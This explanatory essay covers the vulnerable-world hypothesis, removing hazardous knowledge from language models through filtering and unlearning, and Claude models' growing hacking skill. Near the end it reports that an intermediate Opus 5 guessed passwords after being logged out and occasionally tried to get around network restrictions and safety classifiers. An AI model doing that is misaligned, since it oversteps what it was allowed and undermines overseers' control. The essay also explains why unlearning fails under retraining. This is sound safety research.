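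Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire would be practically unknown there, since carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so a chemist who made a little oxygen and a strong spark might set the sands alight across the planet. The inhabitants would have no reason to suspect the danger until they understood the chemistry, and then starting the fire would be trivial. He says he has done only basic checks on whether the example would work.

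The imaginary planet shows how a world could be vulnerable without anyone knowing it, but it is not evidence that ours is. One can accept that useful knowledge comes with dangerous knowledge and still think that people can manage all the dangers. The drug experiment supports the claim about knowledge, and the Evo result adds a little support. Neither comes close to showing that some cheap invention could end civilisation. In 2023 Nielsen called the hypothesis an open question, though he thought no one could reasonably be at all confident that it was false. He has since become more worried, but in 2025 he still knew of no such invention.

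### Why obedience would not be enough

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, applies the hypothesis to artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI that outperforms people at virtually every intellectual task and can act in the physical world. If an ASI did exactly what its user asked, a member of a doomsday cult could ask it for a pandemic virus and for help releasing it. One such cult, Aum Shinrikyo in Japan, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, including some with serious scientific training, and tried to make chemical and biological weapons. Its attacks killed dozens of people but were much less successful than its leaders wanted. Nielsen fears that ASI would increase "the supply of apocalyptic competence".

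A developer could train the AI to refuse, but somebody has to decide which truths are too dangerous to reveal. Armies and open-source groups may decide differently from a company that sells a chatbot, and they can use much of the same engineering to build a less restricted system. Nielsen thinks their job is easier, because understanding the world is a clear goal that can be tested objectively, while restricting a system requires agreement about what to restrict. He therefore regards alignment as unstable, even where it works for a single system. He writes that safety is a property of "a system in a particular environment".

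Nielsen even argues that much alignment work makes matters worse, because it makes AI easier to sell and so speeds up the dangerous discoveries. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It made ChatGPT much more polite, and ChatGPT's success helped start a race among AI companies.

The instability depends partly on how much a superintelligence costs to build. If only a few organisations can afford one, governments have only those few to watch. Nielsen concedes that the first will probably be extremely expensive, but he expects cheaper ones to follow.

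Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's, raised a different objection. He argued that if a single AI ends up controlling the world, it matters enormously whether that AI is aligned. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be only one part of making people safe, and that companies already have strong reasons to pay for it. This is a fair point about where an extra researcher should work, but Nielsen still concedes that alignment would be essential in Byrnes's scenario.

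### Defensive inventions

Nielsen thinks the best reply to his biological scenario is that society has other defences and that AI will make them stronger. People could restrict the equipment for making viruses, screen orders for genetic material, and use AI to help with both. Defences should also become easier to invent as science speeds up. As a small example, the viruses that Evo designed killed bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus.

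He takes this reply seriously because people have dealt with most new technology this way. When chemicals damaged the ozone layer, for example, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. He says existing institutions largely overcame the early problems of thousands of inventions, and he expects the same approach to work well for AI in the short term.

His doubt is about what happens if capabilities jump. In 1945 Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Institutions can't prepare for a weapon that their experts consider impossible. Defence may also cost more than attack, just as fire precautions cost more than starting a fire.

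An attacker also needs only one poison that works, while defenders may face many. But one defence can cover many threats, as a smoke alarm does for fires with different causes. For example, Nielsen mentions a proposal to make ordinary buildings resist airborne disease. Laboratory space built to contain dangerous microbes costs only a few times as much per square foot as San Francisco property, which suggests that a rich society could protect many buildings if it had to.

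Bostrom advises speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. This could help even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, because a defence is worth much more if it arrives before the weapon. But markets tend to supply too little of this protection, since the people who pay for it get only part of the benefit. Bostrom thinks fully stabilising a vulnerable world would take much stronger global governance and policing intensive enough to catch anyone preparing mass destruction. Nielsen is wary of the surveillance this would involve, and wants to know whether people could design it to protect liberty as well.

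The drug company's experiment suggests a more modest defence. Chemical companies could also use a program that predicts toxicity to check orders and flag molecules it predicts are toxic, even if they appear on no list of known poisons. Companies that make DNA have a similar problem, because their current screening can compare orders with databases of known threats, but new sequences call for additional methods. The predictions would be no more reliable for the defender than for the attacker, but a false alarm only delays a chemical company's order, whereas someone trying to make a weapon could waste months on a molecule that turns out to be harmless.

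## Removing hazardous knowledge from a model

Deleting the toxicity estimate would have ruined the drug-discovery program, because chemists need the same estimate to find medicines. Removing hazardous knowledge from a language model may do less damage to its usefulness. The model holds many separate facts, and hardly anyone who uses it for coding or homework needs the ones that would help with a biological weapon. If developers can leave those facts out and keep the rest, the inseparability claim is false for at least one kind of dangerous capability.

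Training a model to refuse and blocking requests with a classifier both leave the hazardous knowledge in the model, which is why people keep finding ways to get it out. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a short account of an experiment in removing such knowledge, observes that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help even if it never refuses.

The difference matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter them. After release, the developer can't see what people ask the model, block requests, or recall copies, so any safety the model has must already be in its parameters.

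### Before training or after it

Data filtering happens before training. The developer decides which subjects are hazardous, uses a program to find and remove training documents about them, and trains a new model on the rest. The model is never trained to predict the removed text, so if the filter works, it has no hazardous knowledge to suppress. But a developer who later finds that the filter missed something has to train again from the beginning.

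Unlearning starts with a trained model. The developer collects a "forget set" of texts that contain the unwanted knowledge and a "retain set" of texts that represent what the model should keep, then trains the model further to make it worse on the forget set without making it worse on the retain set. The crudest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set, so that each small change makes the model less likely to produce those texts. Unlearning takes far less compute than retraining from scratch, and it can be applied to a model that somebody else trained. But the parameters that hold the unwanted knowledge are also used for other things, and the developer usually doesn't know which parameters they are.

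Much of the work on unlearning hazardous knowledge goes back to 2024, when Nathaniel Li and colleagues published WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to biological weapons and cyberattacks. The questions are fairly harmless, but they stand in for knowledge too dangerous to print in a test, on the assumption that a model that fails these easier questions will also lack the more dangerous knowledge. The same team introduced RMU, a method that disturbs the signals inside the model when it processes hazardous text and tries to leave them unchanged when it processes other text.

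Other researchers soon found that they could largely undo RMU, and later methods have the same weakness. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a modest amount of retraining consistently undoes the existing techniques for making a model resist tampering. It quotes an explanation from a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, that further training usually puts a thin "wrapper" around what a model can do, which gives the illusion that the skill has changed. If so, unlearning blocks the use of a skill the model still has, like the colour check on the red-only car.

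### What O'Brien and colleagues found

O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether filtering does better. Earlier open studies had used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. This team trained a series of models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

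The filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of technical terms that another language model extracted from scientific papers related to biological threats. Documents containing fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, pass without further checks. A small classifier, trained on examples that experts had labelled, then classifies the rest by their content. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

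The team compared two main versions of the filter. The "strong" filter skips the classifier and discards every document with two or more listed words, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. The "weak" filter does the same in the main phase but uses the classifier in a shorter final phase, so it keeps more ordinary biology documents in that phase.

WMDP is easy to game. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions, compared with 25% for blind guessing. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The scores were as follows.

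| Training data | Biothreat questions, options shown together | Biothreat questions, answers rated separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

When the models rated each answer separately, the filtered ones did about as well as guessing. When they saw the options side by side, the filtered models scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. Some of that margin is probably skill at taking tests, but some could be knowledge that the filter missed or that the models worked out from ordinary biology. Filtering barely changed general ability. The weakly filtered model scored slightly higher than the unfiltered one, but the gap was under two points and may not mean much.

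The filtered models were also much harder to tamper with than models that had undergone unlearning. They still substantially resisted relearning the hazardous knowledge after the team retrained them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The researchers count this as more than a tenfold improvement on the best methods applied after training. Retraining on unrelated encyclopaedia articles rapidly weakened the alternative safeguard but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Judged by how much work it takes to restore, the knowledge appears to be absent.

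Even so, 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of what the models were originally trained on. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this isn't very much, and that someone able to do a little retraining could easily do more. They expect getting good material to retrain on to be harder. The WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and those are deliberately harmless.

The team thought a model would be even safer if it had learned false facts about biological threats, so in a side experiment they had another AI rewrite the hazardous papers with errors and added these versions to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores instead of lowering them. The team suspects that even wrong documents made the models more familiar with biological ideas, which helped them guess. If so, the test partly measures general familiarity with the subject, which a developer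 can't remove by deleting particular facts.

### Sorting the documents

Companies that train the largest models have tried filtering too. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. The model's margin over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, and its useful capabilities survived. On a four-option test, where guessing scores 25%, a model's accuracy would fall from 55% to 45%, for example. Such a drop would be worth having, but the model would keep two-thirds of its advantage over guessing.

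Filters let some hazardous material through partly because nobody can sort so many documents accurately. Hazardous details turn up in otherwise harmless texts, and classifiers that use little compute miss some hazardous documents and flag some harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that the biology classifier in O'Brien's study catches 98% of the documents it is meant to catch, but only 44% of those it flags should be flagged. The developer must either discard a good deal of harmless biology or let more of the dangerous kind through.

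Sorting is easier when the data come with labels. A genome in a database is normally labeled with the name of its organism, so the developer of a DNA model can leave out whole groups of viruses. The researchers who designed the bacteria-killing viruses did this, and the developers of Evo 2, another model in the Evo family, also left out certain viral sequences. But a model might still infer something about a missing group from a related one it has seen, or a user could supply the missing sequences. To learn whether a model lacks the ability to work with the excluded viruses, testers have to try to restore that ability, as they do with text models.

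Shilov and colleagues, whose research came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked for a method that would work despite bad labels. Their method lets the model learn the hazardous subject but confines that knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can delete.

1. Before training, the developer reserves a small group of parameters in each layer for the hazardous subject.
2. A classifier sorts the documents into hazardous, harmless and uncertain.
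3. When the model trains on a hazardous document, only the reserved parameters may change. When it trains on a harmless one, the reserved parameters are set to zero, so the rest of the network has to manage without them. Uncertain documents can change everything.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero for good.

Their first test used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the "hazardous" subject. They deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the parameters reserved for Spanish, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. With an ordinary filter, the model would have learned from all of the unlabelled Spanish. The method leaks less because the reserved parameters soon handle Spanish best, so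 even unlabelled Spanish mostly changes those parameters. Leakage also fell as the models grew, although the largest in that comparison had only 64 million parameters.

The second test was closer to the real problem. The team trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They compared their method with a filter that dropped only the biology articles and a stricter one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. They scored each model by how badly it predicted text on a subject. Their method reduced knowledge of biology more than either filter did, and preserved more knowledge of the neighbouring sciences than the strict filter. It slowed general learning by about 6%. Restoring the biology knowledge took as much retraining as it did after the strict filter, and seven times as much as after RMU.

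Even the filter that removed only biology articles made the model worse at medicine, chemistry and earth science than a model trained on everything. The researchers had expected this, since biology helps with those subjects. The result is a small, direct measurement of the effect Yudkowsky's argument predicts, that removing unwanted knowledge also removes some useful skill.

These models are too small to answer WMDP questions meaningfully, so the experiment tested how well they predict biology articles, which is very different from testing whether they could help with a weapon. Anthropic has since worked with AE Studio on GRAM, another method for controlling access to dual-use knowledge. A leading machine-learning conference singled out GRAM in 2026, according to AE Studio's *CBRN risk mitigation with Anthropic*. Anthropic has not tested GRAM on its largest models or used it in any version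 of Claude. It also warns that filtering and methods like GRAM may both be unable to remove certain dual-use skills cleanly, because those skills are too closely connected to general knowledge.

If the methods do work at full size, a developer could give some users the hazardous knowledge and withhold it from others. The approach of Shilov and colleagues produces two models from one training run, one with the knowledge and one without it. A laboratory that works on vaccines could use the model with the biology intact, and everyone else would get the other.

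### Damage to the science next door

Wikipedia is divided by subject, but dangerous and legitimate work often fall within the same subject. A security engineer who repairs a flaw and a thief who exploits it both need to understand it. Two papers from 2026 test whether unlearning can remove the harmful use of an idea while keeping the harmless use.

Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, built 2,583 pairs of examples covering 68 ideas, such as cybersecurity, social engineering (tricking people into giving up secrets) and disinformation. Each pair has one harmful and one harmless use of the same idea. Older tests such as WMDP check that the hazardous answers have gone and that general knowledge has survived, but a model could pass both checks after losing all its knowledge of, say, network security. Kale and Harris instead have another AI grade the answers, and calculate

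separation = helpfulness on harmless questions − harmfulness on harmful questions.

A model that refused everything would score about 0, and so would one that helped everybody equally. A perfect score is 1.

Kale and Harris first trained several open-weight models on both halves of the pairs, then applied four unlearning methods to remove the harmful half. On Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the best method was RMU, with a separation of 0.31. Gradient ascent reduced harm more than RMU did, but it cut helpfulness from 0.59 to 0.22. A copy of Llama trained only on the harmless examples reached a separation of 0.62, twice RMU's score. Training another copy to refuse the harmful requests didn't remove any knowledge, but that copy scored 0.43, higher than all four unlearning methods.

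Removal may work better on bigger models. When Kale and Harris tested three of Alibaba's Qwen models, RMU's separation was 0.26 on the smallest and 0.53 on the largest. But they left out subjects as severe as bioterrorism, so their results concern fraud and disinformation more than catastrophe. They also taught the models the harmful examples shortly before removing them, whereas a model picks up real hazardous knowledge over its whole training, which gives that knowledge more time to become mixed with everything else.

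Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tries to protect the neighbouring science by geometry. A layer in a neural network takes a list of numbers h and multiplies it by a table of weights W. Unlearning adds some change D to the weights. Ronchetti first runs harmless questions from the same field through the model and records the values of h they produce. These lie mostly along a limited number of directions, which become the columns of a matrix V. The method then passes the change through a second matrix, P = I − VVᵀ, which deletes whatever part of h lies along those directions. The altered layer computes

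(W + DP)h = Wh + DPh.

If h lies entirely along the harmless directions, Ph = 0 and the layer gives Wh, as before. The unlearning can act only on the part of h outside those directions. In the layers that Ronchetti altered, the harmless directions took up 8% of the dimensions on average, which leaves plenty of room for the change. However, the guarantee depends on how representative the sample of harmless questions is, and even within that sample it covers only about 95% of the variation.

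Ronchetti acknowledges that the treatment made one Qwen model much more likely to refuse but removed almost none of its knowledge. The share of harmful requests it complied with fell from about 23% to 4%, and it still responded to every harmless one. Separation, which Ronchetti measures by counting refusals, rose from 0.77 to 0.96, but the model's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. A model that rarely refused before the treatment still rarely refused afterward. The harmless score counts responses without checking whether they are right.

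Unlearning did remove knowledge from one of the four models, IBM's Granite-4.2-3B. Its cybersecurity score fell from 38.4% to 28.1%, close to chance. Its score on a general exam covering 57 subjects also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%, so it had lost much other knowledge too. In all the models and settings that Ronchetti tried, the general score dropped whenever the hazardous-knowledge score dropped substantially.

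That is the best evidence for inseparability in this literature, though it comes from small models and only two related methods. It also fits poorly with Deep Ignorance, where the hazardous scores fell and the general ones didn't. The timing probably explains much of the difference. A model never trained on the hazardous papers develops its other knowledge without relying on them, whereas unlearning has to remove hazardous knowledge from a network that already uses the same parameters for several purposes. The subject may matter too, since Deep Ignorance removed knowledge of biology and Ronchetti was trying to remove knowledge of hacking.

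### Facts and reasoning

O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering works for precise scientific facts because these come from a small share of documents, which a developer can find and remove. They expect it to work less well for general tendencies, such as being rude or going along with harmful requests, which don't depend on precise knowledge. Two other teams had filtered toxic and harmful text out of training data, and their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data.

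Reasoning is even harder to filter out than a tendency. A model presumably learns to follow an argument or plan an experiment from nearly all its training text, including physics lectures, detective stories and complaints about broken software, so a developer can't remove the skill by removing particular documents. A model without the skill would also be of little use. The filtering experiments show that a developer can keep some dangerous facts out of a useful model, but they don't show that anyone can separate dangerous reasoning from useful reasoning, and point 8 of Yudkowsky's list is about methods of solving problems rather than facts.

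One way a model that reasons well can make up for missing facts is to look them up. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. An additional safeguard applied after training made the models much worse at using the summaries, but none of the team's defences withstood a combination of attacks.

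The researchers note that if a model can find the information with a search engine, so can its user, and the model may then add little. That is reassuring for a fact on a single page, but less so for information scattered across forty papers that a novice couldn't understand, because reading and combining them is the kind of work people want a capable model to do.

Some critics go further and argue that filtering the training data is redundant. A developer still has to stop the model from looking up hazardous facts, either by making it refuse or by detecting the attempt, and a developer who could do that reliably wouldn't need to filter. But these safeguards do fail, so a model that has to be given the facts is still harder to misuse than one that learned them in training. Lookup can even be an advantage for a company that keeps its model on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest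 that such a company could train the model without dual-use facts, then give trusted users access to a database that contains them.

The other way is to work the facts out again from other knowledge, as people originally did. How far a model could do this depends on the kind of fact. If a developer removed every mention of future eclipses from the training data, a model that understood the orbits of the Earth and the Moon could still calculate when the next one was due. But if the developer removed a stranger's telephone number, even a very intelligent model couldn't work it out. Many facts in biology are like the telephone number. For example, one sample question from WMDP is about which mutations appeared in an animal experiment, and somebody had to do the experiment to find out.

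There is little direct evidence on how well AI can rederive hazardous knowledge. The closest case is the drug-discovery program that proposed some known chemical weapons, but its makers had aimed it at similar substances, and it searched by generating and scoring candidates rather than by reasoning step by step. The filtered models scored better than guessing on the ordinary multiple-choice questions. Some of that might come from rederivation, but test-taking tricks and hazardous text that the filter missed could also explain it.

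The same experiment still needs to be done on a model that reasons well. It would mean training a leading model without a body of hazardous but testable knowledge, giving it plenty of time to think and no way to look anything up, and measuring how much it recovered. None of the experiments here comes close to that. O'Brien's models answered single questions and had no training in following instructions, and their makers stopped training once the unfiltered one got half of the original WMDP biology questions right. The best results for a safeguard that depends on ignorance come from models that lack the reasoning ability dangerous models will have.

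O'Brien writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that aggressive filtering may work for a time but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve", and he worries that companies treat it as a robust solution. He wants open-weight developers to invest heavily in models that can neither learn the dangerous material nor reason about it when a user supplies it, though he thinks the science needed for this looks very hard.

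A model should stay ignorant longest in fields where it can't check its guesses. Finding out that an idea about a virus is wrong may take months in a laboratory, and the model can't shorten that much by thinking. Testing an idea about software takes seconds on a computer, so a model that is good at programming can learn what it was never taught by trying things until one works. That may be part of why Claude Opus 5 learned hacking even though Anthropic had left cyber tasks out of its training.

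## Claude Opus 5: a model not trained on hacking that learned it anyway

Anthropic had already reported something similar in April 2026 about an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was strikingly good at breaking into software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to do this. They traced the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and said the same improvements made the model better at both repairing and exploiting flaws. Their claim is very close to point 8 of Yudkowsky's list, although his is about useful skill in general rather than just cybersecurity.

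A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it to gain unauthorised control. Someone who notices that a shop's back window doesn't latch has found a vulnerability, but still needs an exploit to get through the window and past the alarm.

Carlini and colleagues used a very simple method to look for vulnerabilities. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access, gave the model a paragraph that amounted to "please find a security vulnerability in this program", and let it work without further help. The model read the code for possible flaws and ran the program to check them. Programmers track down ordinary bugs in much the same way.

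One flaw the model found was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. When one computer sends data to another, it numbers the bytes, and the receiver reports which ranges have arrived. The sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported range was plausible, but not the start. To decide which of two positions a and b came first, it calculated a − b in 32-bit arithmetic and checked whether the result was negative. These numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so the method works only when a and b are less than 2³¹ apart, just as nobody can tell from a clock face whether six o'clock comes before or after twelve. An attacker could report a start about 2³¹ away from the real data. OpenBSD would then treat this position as both before the gap and after the last byte received. It would delete the only gap on its list,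 then crash trying to attach a new one to it.

Finding this vulnerability took careful reading, some arithmetic, and imagining what would happen if someone sent a number that no computer would send in normal use. Programmers need the same skills to write reliable software, so a model could get better at finding vulnerabilities without being trained on hacking.

Building exploits looks more like a separate skill. Mythos Preview's predecessor, Opus 4.6, could find vulnerabilities but hardly ever exploit them. When Carlini and colleagues had it attack flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Even Mythos Preview sometimes found a flaw but didn't produce a working exploit for it, as with one in the software that isolates customers' programs on a shared server.

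Other developers' models have improved in the same way. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests such models, says that two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then reached about the same level as Mythos Preview in the Institute's tests, and that the Institute increasingly sees such skill as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published its training data, so outsiders largely have to trust that the skill is a by-product.

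### Attempts to hold the skill back

If hacking skill comes from general ability, leaving hacking out of the training shouldn't prevent it. Anthropic's next few models come close to a natural experiment on this, where someone changes one factor for their own reasons and others can study the results.

Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview and said it would test new safeguards on less capable models first. The first was Claude Opus 4.7, which it released to the public about a week later. Anthropic said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, which means reducing them more than its other skills. It didn't explain how in the announcement.

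The effort seems to have had little effect. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1%, down from 73.8% for Opus 4.6. A drop of under one point is weak evidence that the effort worked. Opus 4.7 was clearly better at software engineering, so the effort might have cancelled out a gain on CyberGym, but the model also lost more than four points on a test of web search, a skill nobody has any reason to suppress. Opus 4.7 also kept the little exploit skill that Opus 4.6 had. It produced a working Firefox exploit in 1.2% of attempts, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8.

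Anthropic took a simpler approach with Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, and Opus 5, released that July. Quartz (2026) reported that the company deliberately withheld cyber-focused training from both. This is a weaker measure than data filtering, because the developer sets no training tasks in the subject but need not remove material about it from the training data.

Opus 4.8 gave some reason to think this might be enough. It was better at programming than Opus 4.7, but in one of Anthropic's tests its best attacks were slightly less advanced. In another, its success rate with Firefox rose to 8.8%, still far below Mythos Preview's 70.8%.

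### What Opus 5 could do

Eight weeks later, Opus 5 was much better at all of this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares it with Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran these tests with the models' safeguards off.

| Test | What the model has to do | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | Turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into the power to run any code | 2 | 99 | 132 |
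| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | Find a flaw in open-source software and at least make the program crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, top scores | Use the flaw to take control of what the program does next | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147, working exploits in 250 attempts | Turn known crashes into a way of reading and copying a secret file | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | Carry out an attack in many dependent stages on a simulated network | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

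ExploitBench uses 41 recent vulnerabilities. The model gets the flawed software and the patch that fixes it, and has to work out an attack from them. It can earn up to 16 points for steps ranging from causing a crash to running code of its choice. Opus 5 averaged about 10 points, Mythos 5 about 11, and Opus 4.8 fewer than 6. These averages come from runs in which the testing software prompted a model to keep trying if it stopped early. The complete exploits in the table also include those from runs without this prompting.

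In OSS-Fuzz the model has to find the flaw itself. Anthropic gives it an entry point into an up-to-date program, with no hint about where to look, and repeats this for about 830 entry points in 228 projects. Opus 5 found something about as often as Mythos 5, but it took full control only 4 times, against 13 for Mythos 5. With numbers this small, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in twenty even if each of the 17 full takeovers had been equally likely to come from either model.

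The Firefox test has larger numbers and points the same way. Anthropic hands the model crashes that Opus 4.6 discovered, in a version of the browser without some of its usual protections, so the test is mostly about what the model can do with a flaw that somebody else has found. A model gets half marks for gaining control of one of the processor's registers, the small stores that hold the numbers it is working on, and full marks for a working exploit. The chance of a full exploit can be split in two:

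P(full exploit) = P(at least half marks) × P(full exploit, given at least half marks).

For Opus 4.8 this comes to 69% × 13%, for Opus 5 to 87% × 60%, and for Mythos 5 to 90% × 98%. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were almost equally good at getting a foothold, but once they had one, Mythos 5 nearly always went on to succeed, while Opus 5 failed four times in ten.

That shortfall is important. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, warns against conflating the discovery of vulnerabilities with the development of exploits. The two skills also differ in who benefits from them, since a company that wants to repair its software needs to find the flaws but can often fix them without building a full attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that their greatest concern about Mythos Preview was its ability to turn flaws into the parts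 of an attack and combine those parts into a complete one.

Opus 5 also did better on ExploitGym, a public set of 869 real vulnerabilities, and came close to Mythos 5 when each attempt could last two hours. However, each model judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw, so a model that judged itself leniently would get too high a score.

### The simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on its "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks with weaknesses common in real ones, such as outdated software and reused passwords. The model starts inside the network with a goal, such as stealing data, and has to get from machine to machine to achieve it.

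One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts, which the Institute considered comparable to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. This shows that Opus 5 can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to measure its success rate precisely. A model with a true success rate of 60% would succeed eight or more times out of ten about one time in six.

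On "Doing Life", a similar network with basic defences such as anti-virus software on every machine, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model, but on average it completed fewer steps than Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system, and only Mythos Preview had finished it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 5 didn't finish, but on average it got further than Mythos 5.

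The Institute concluded that Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview are about equally capable of attacking small company networks with weak security, once they have access. Anthropic places Opus 5 behind Mythos 5 overall. I don't think these judgements conflict, because they rest on tests of different skills. An attacker who finds a reused password can often get into the next machine without building a new exploit, so success on the Institute's test ranges probably depends more on persistence and planning than on exploit development, where Opus 5 is weaker. This can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 5 also did much worse than Mythos 5 on CyScenarioBench, which involves long attacks in many stages too. CyScenarioBench includes defences that respond and simulated employees who may notice something, while the Institute's ranges have no active defenders. An attack that succeeds on those ranges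 could therefore fail on a network with a competent security team.

### Reading the result against Yudkowsky's claim

Opus 5 is good evidence that a developer can't keep a dangerous skill out of a model just by not teaching it. Anthropic didn't train it on hacking, yet the number of working Firefox exploits rose from 22 to 131 between two models released eight weeks apart. Anthropic thought the skill probably came from general improvements. It also gave Opus 5 nearly the same safeguards against hacking as its most capable public model, which wouldn't have been necessary if Opus 5 were too unskilled at hacking to be dangerous.

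The model sometimes used such skill without being asked. During pilot use inside Anthropic, an intermediate version of Opus 5 was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic's monitoring also caught the model occasionally trying to get around network restrictions or safety classifiers. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and Anthropic attributes them to the model trying to finish the user's task, not to any goal of its own. This fits Nate Soares's point about plans and obstacles. Guessing passwords takes little skill, but it shows the same persistence that makes a model useful on a long programming job.

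However, the evidence supports a narrower claim than Yudkowsky's. Anthropic trained Opus 5 intensively on programming, and hacking is largely programming, so the model's hacking ability is evidence that skill carries over between closely related tasks. Yudkowsky claims that skill carries over much further, from research and planning in general to any dangerous project that needs them.

The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 in writing exploits suggests that selective training might provide some safety. Anthropic considers the two models comparable at AI research. On the six AI research tasks it reports, Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 on three and lost on three. For example, Opus 5 made one small piece of code run 449 times faster, and Mythos 5 made it run 431 times faster. On the harder of two tasks about speeding up the training of a language model, Opus 5 achieved a 14-fold speed-up and Mythos 5 an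 8-fold one. If general ability alone determined how well a model writes exploits, the two should have been comparable at that too.

In Anthropic's automated tests of skills relevant to chemical and biological weapons, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5, and sometimes slightly better. These results make its shortfall with exploits look even more specific, although Anthropic judged Mythos 5 the stronger model in biology and chemistry because of other evidence.

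It is hard to attribute Opus 5's weaker performance at exploits to Anthropic withholding the training, because Mythos Preview is much better at building them and, by Anthropic's account, had no explicit training in hacking either. Mythos Preview produced working Firefox exploits in 70.8% of attempts, against 52.4% for Opus 5. On OSS-Fuzz, Mythos Preview had some success on 76.7% of targets, slightly fewer than Opus 5, but it took full control 12 times and Opus 5 only 4. Whatever made Mythos Preview better than Opus 5 might also explain why Mythos 5 is better.

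The explanation for the gap depends largely on what "explicitly" means. A large collection of ordinary programming tasks will include some about security, such as repairing a login page or finding out why a program crashes on a strange file. Anthropic may have left such tasks in Mythos Preview's training because it wasn't aiming at hacking, and removed them from Opus 5's because it was trying to avoid it. Then both descriptions would be accurate, and selective training would have caused the gap. If Anthropic left the same tasks in both times, something else must have caused it.

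### What else could explain the gap

The models probably differ in many ways besides their training in hacking. Anthropic doesn't publish their sizes, and Mythos 5 may well be larger. A larger model may be better at carrying out the many steps of an exploit, where one mistake ruins the attempt, even if a smaller one can match it on shorter tasks. That would explain why Opus 5 kept pace at finding flaws but fell behind at exploiting them, even if selective training had no effect.

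The company doesn't publish the training data either. It describes the data for Opus 5 as a mixture of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated. The synthetic data could matter a great deal, because if a model that was good at hacking wrote some of the programming examples, Opus 5 might have picked up some of that model's habits. Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether this happened.

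Even a developer that sets no hacking tasks will train its model on a lot of security work. Public code comes with bug reports, notes explaining what a patch fixes, and small programs that reproduce crashes for study. This material is useful to programmers, but it also shows where software tends to break and how to break it, so "not trained on hacking" is a looser description than it sounds.

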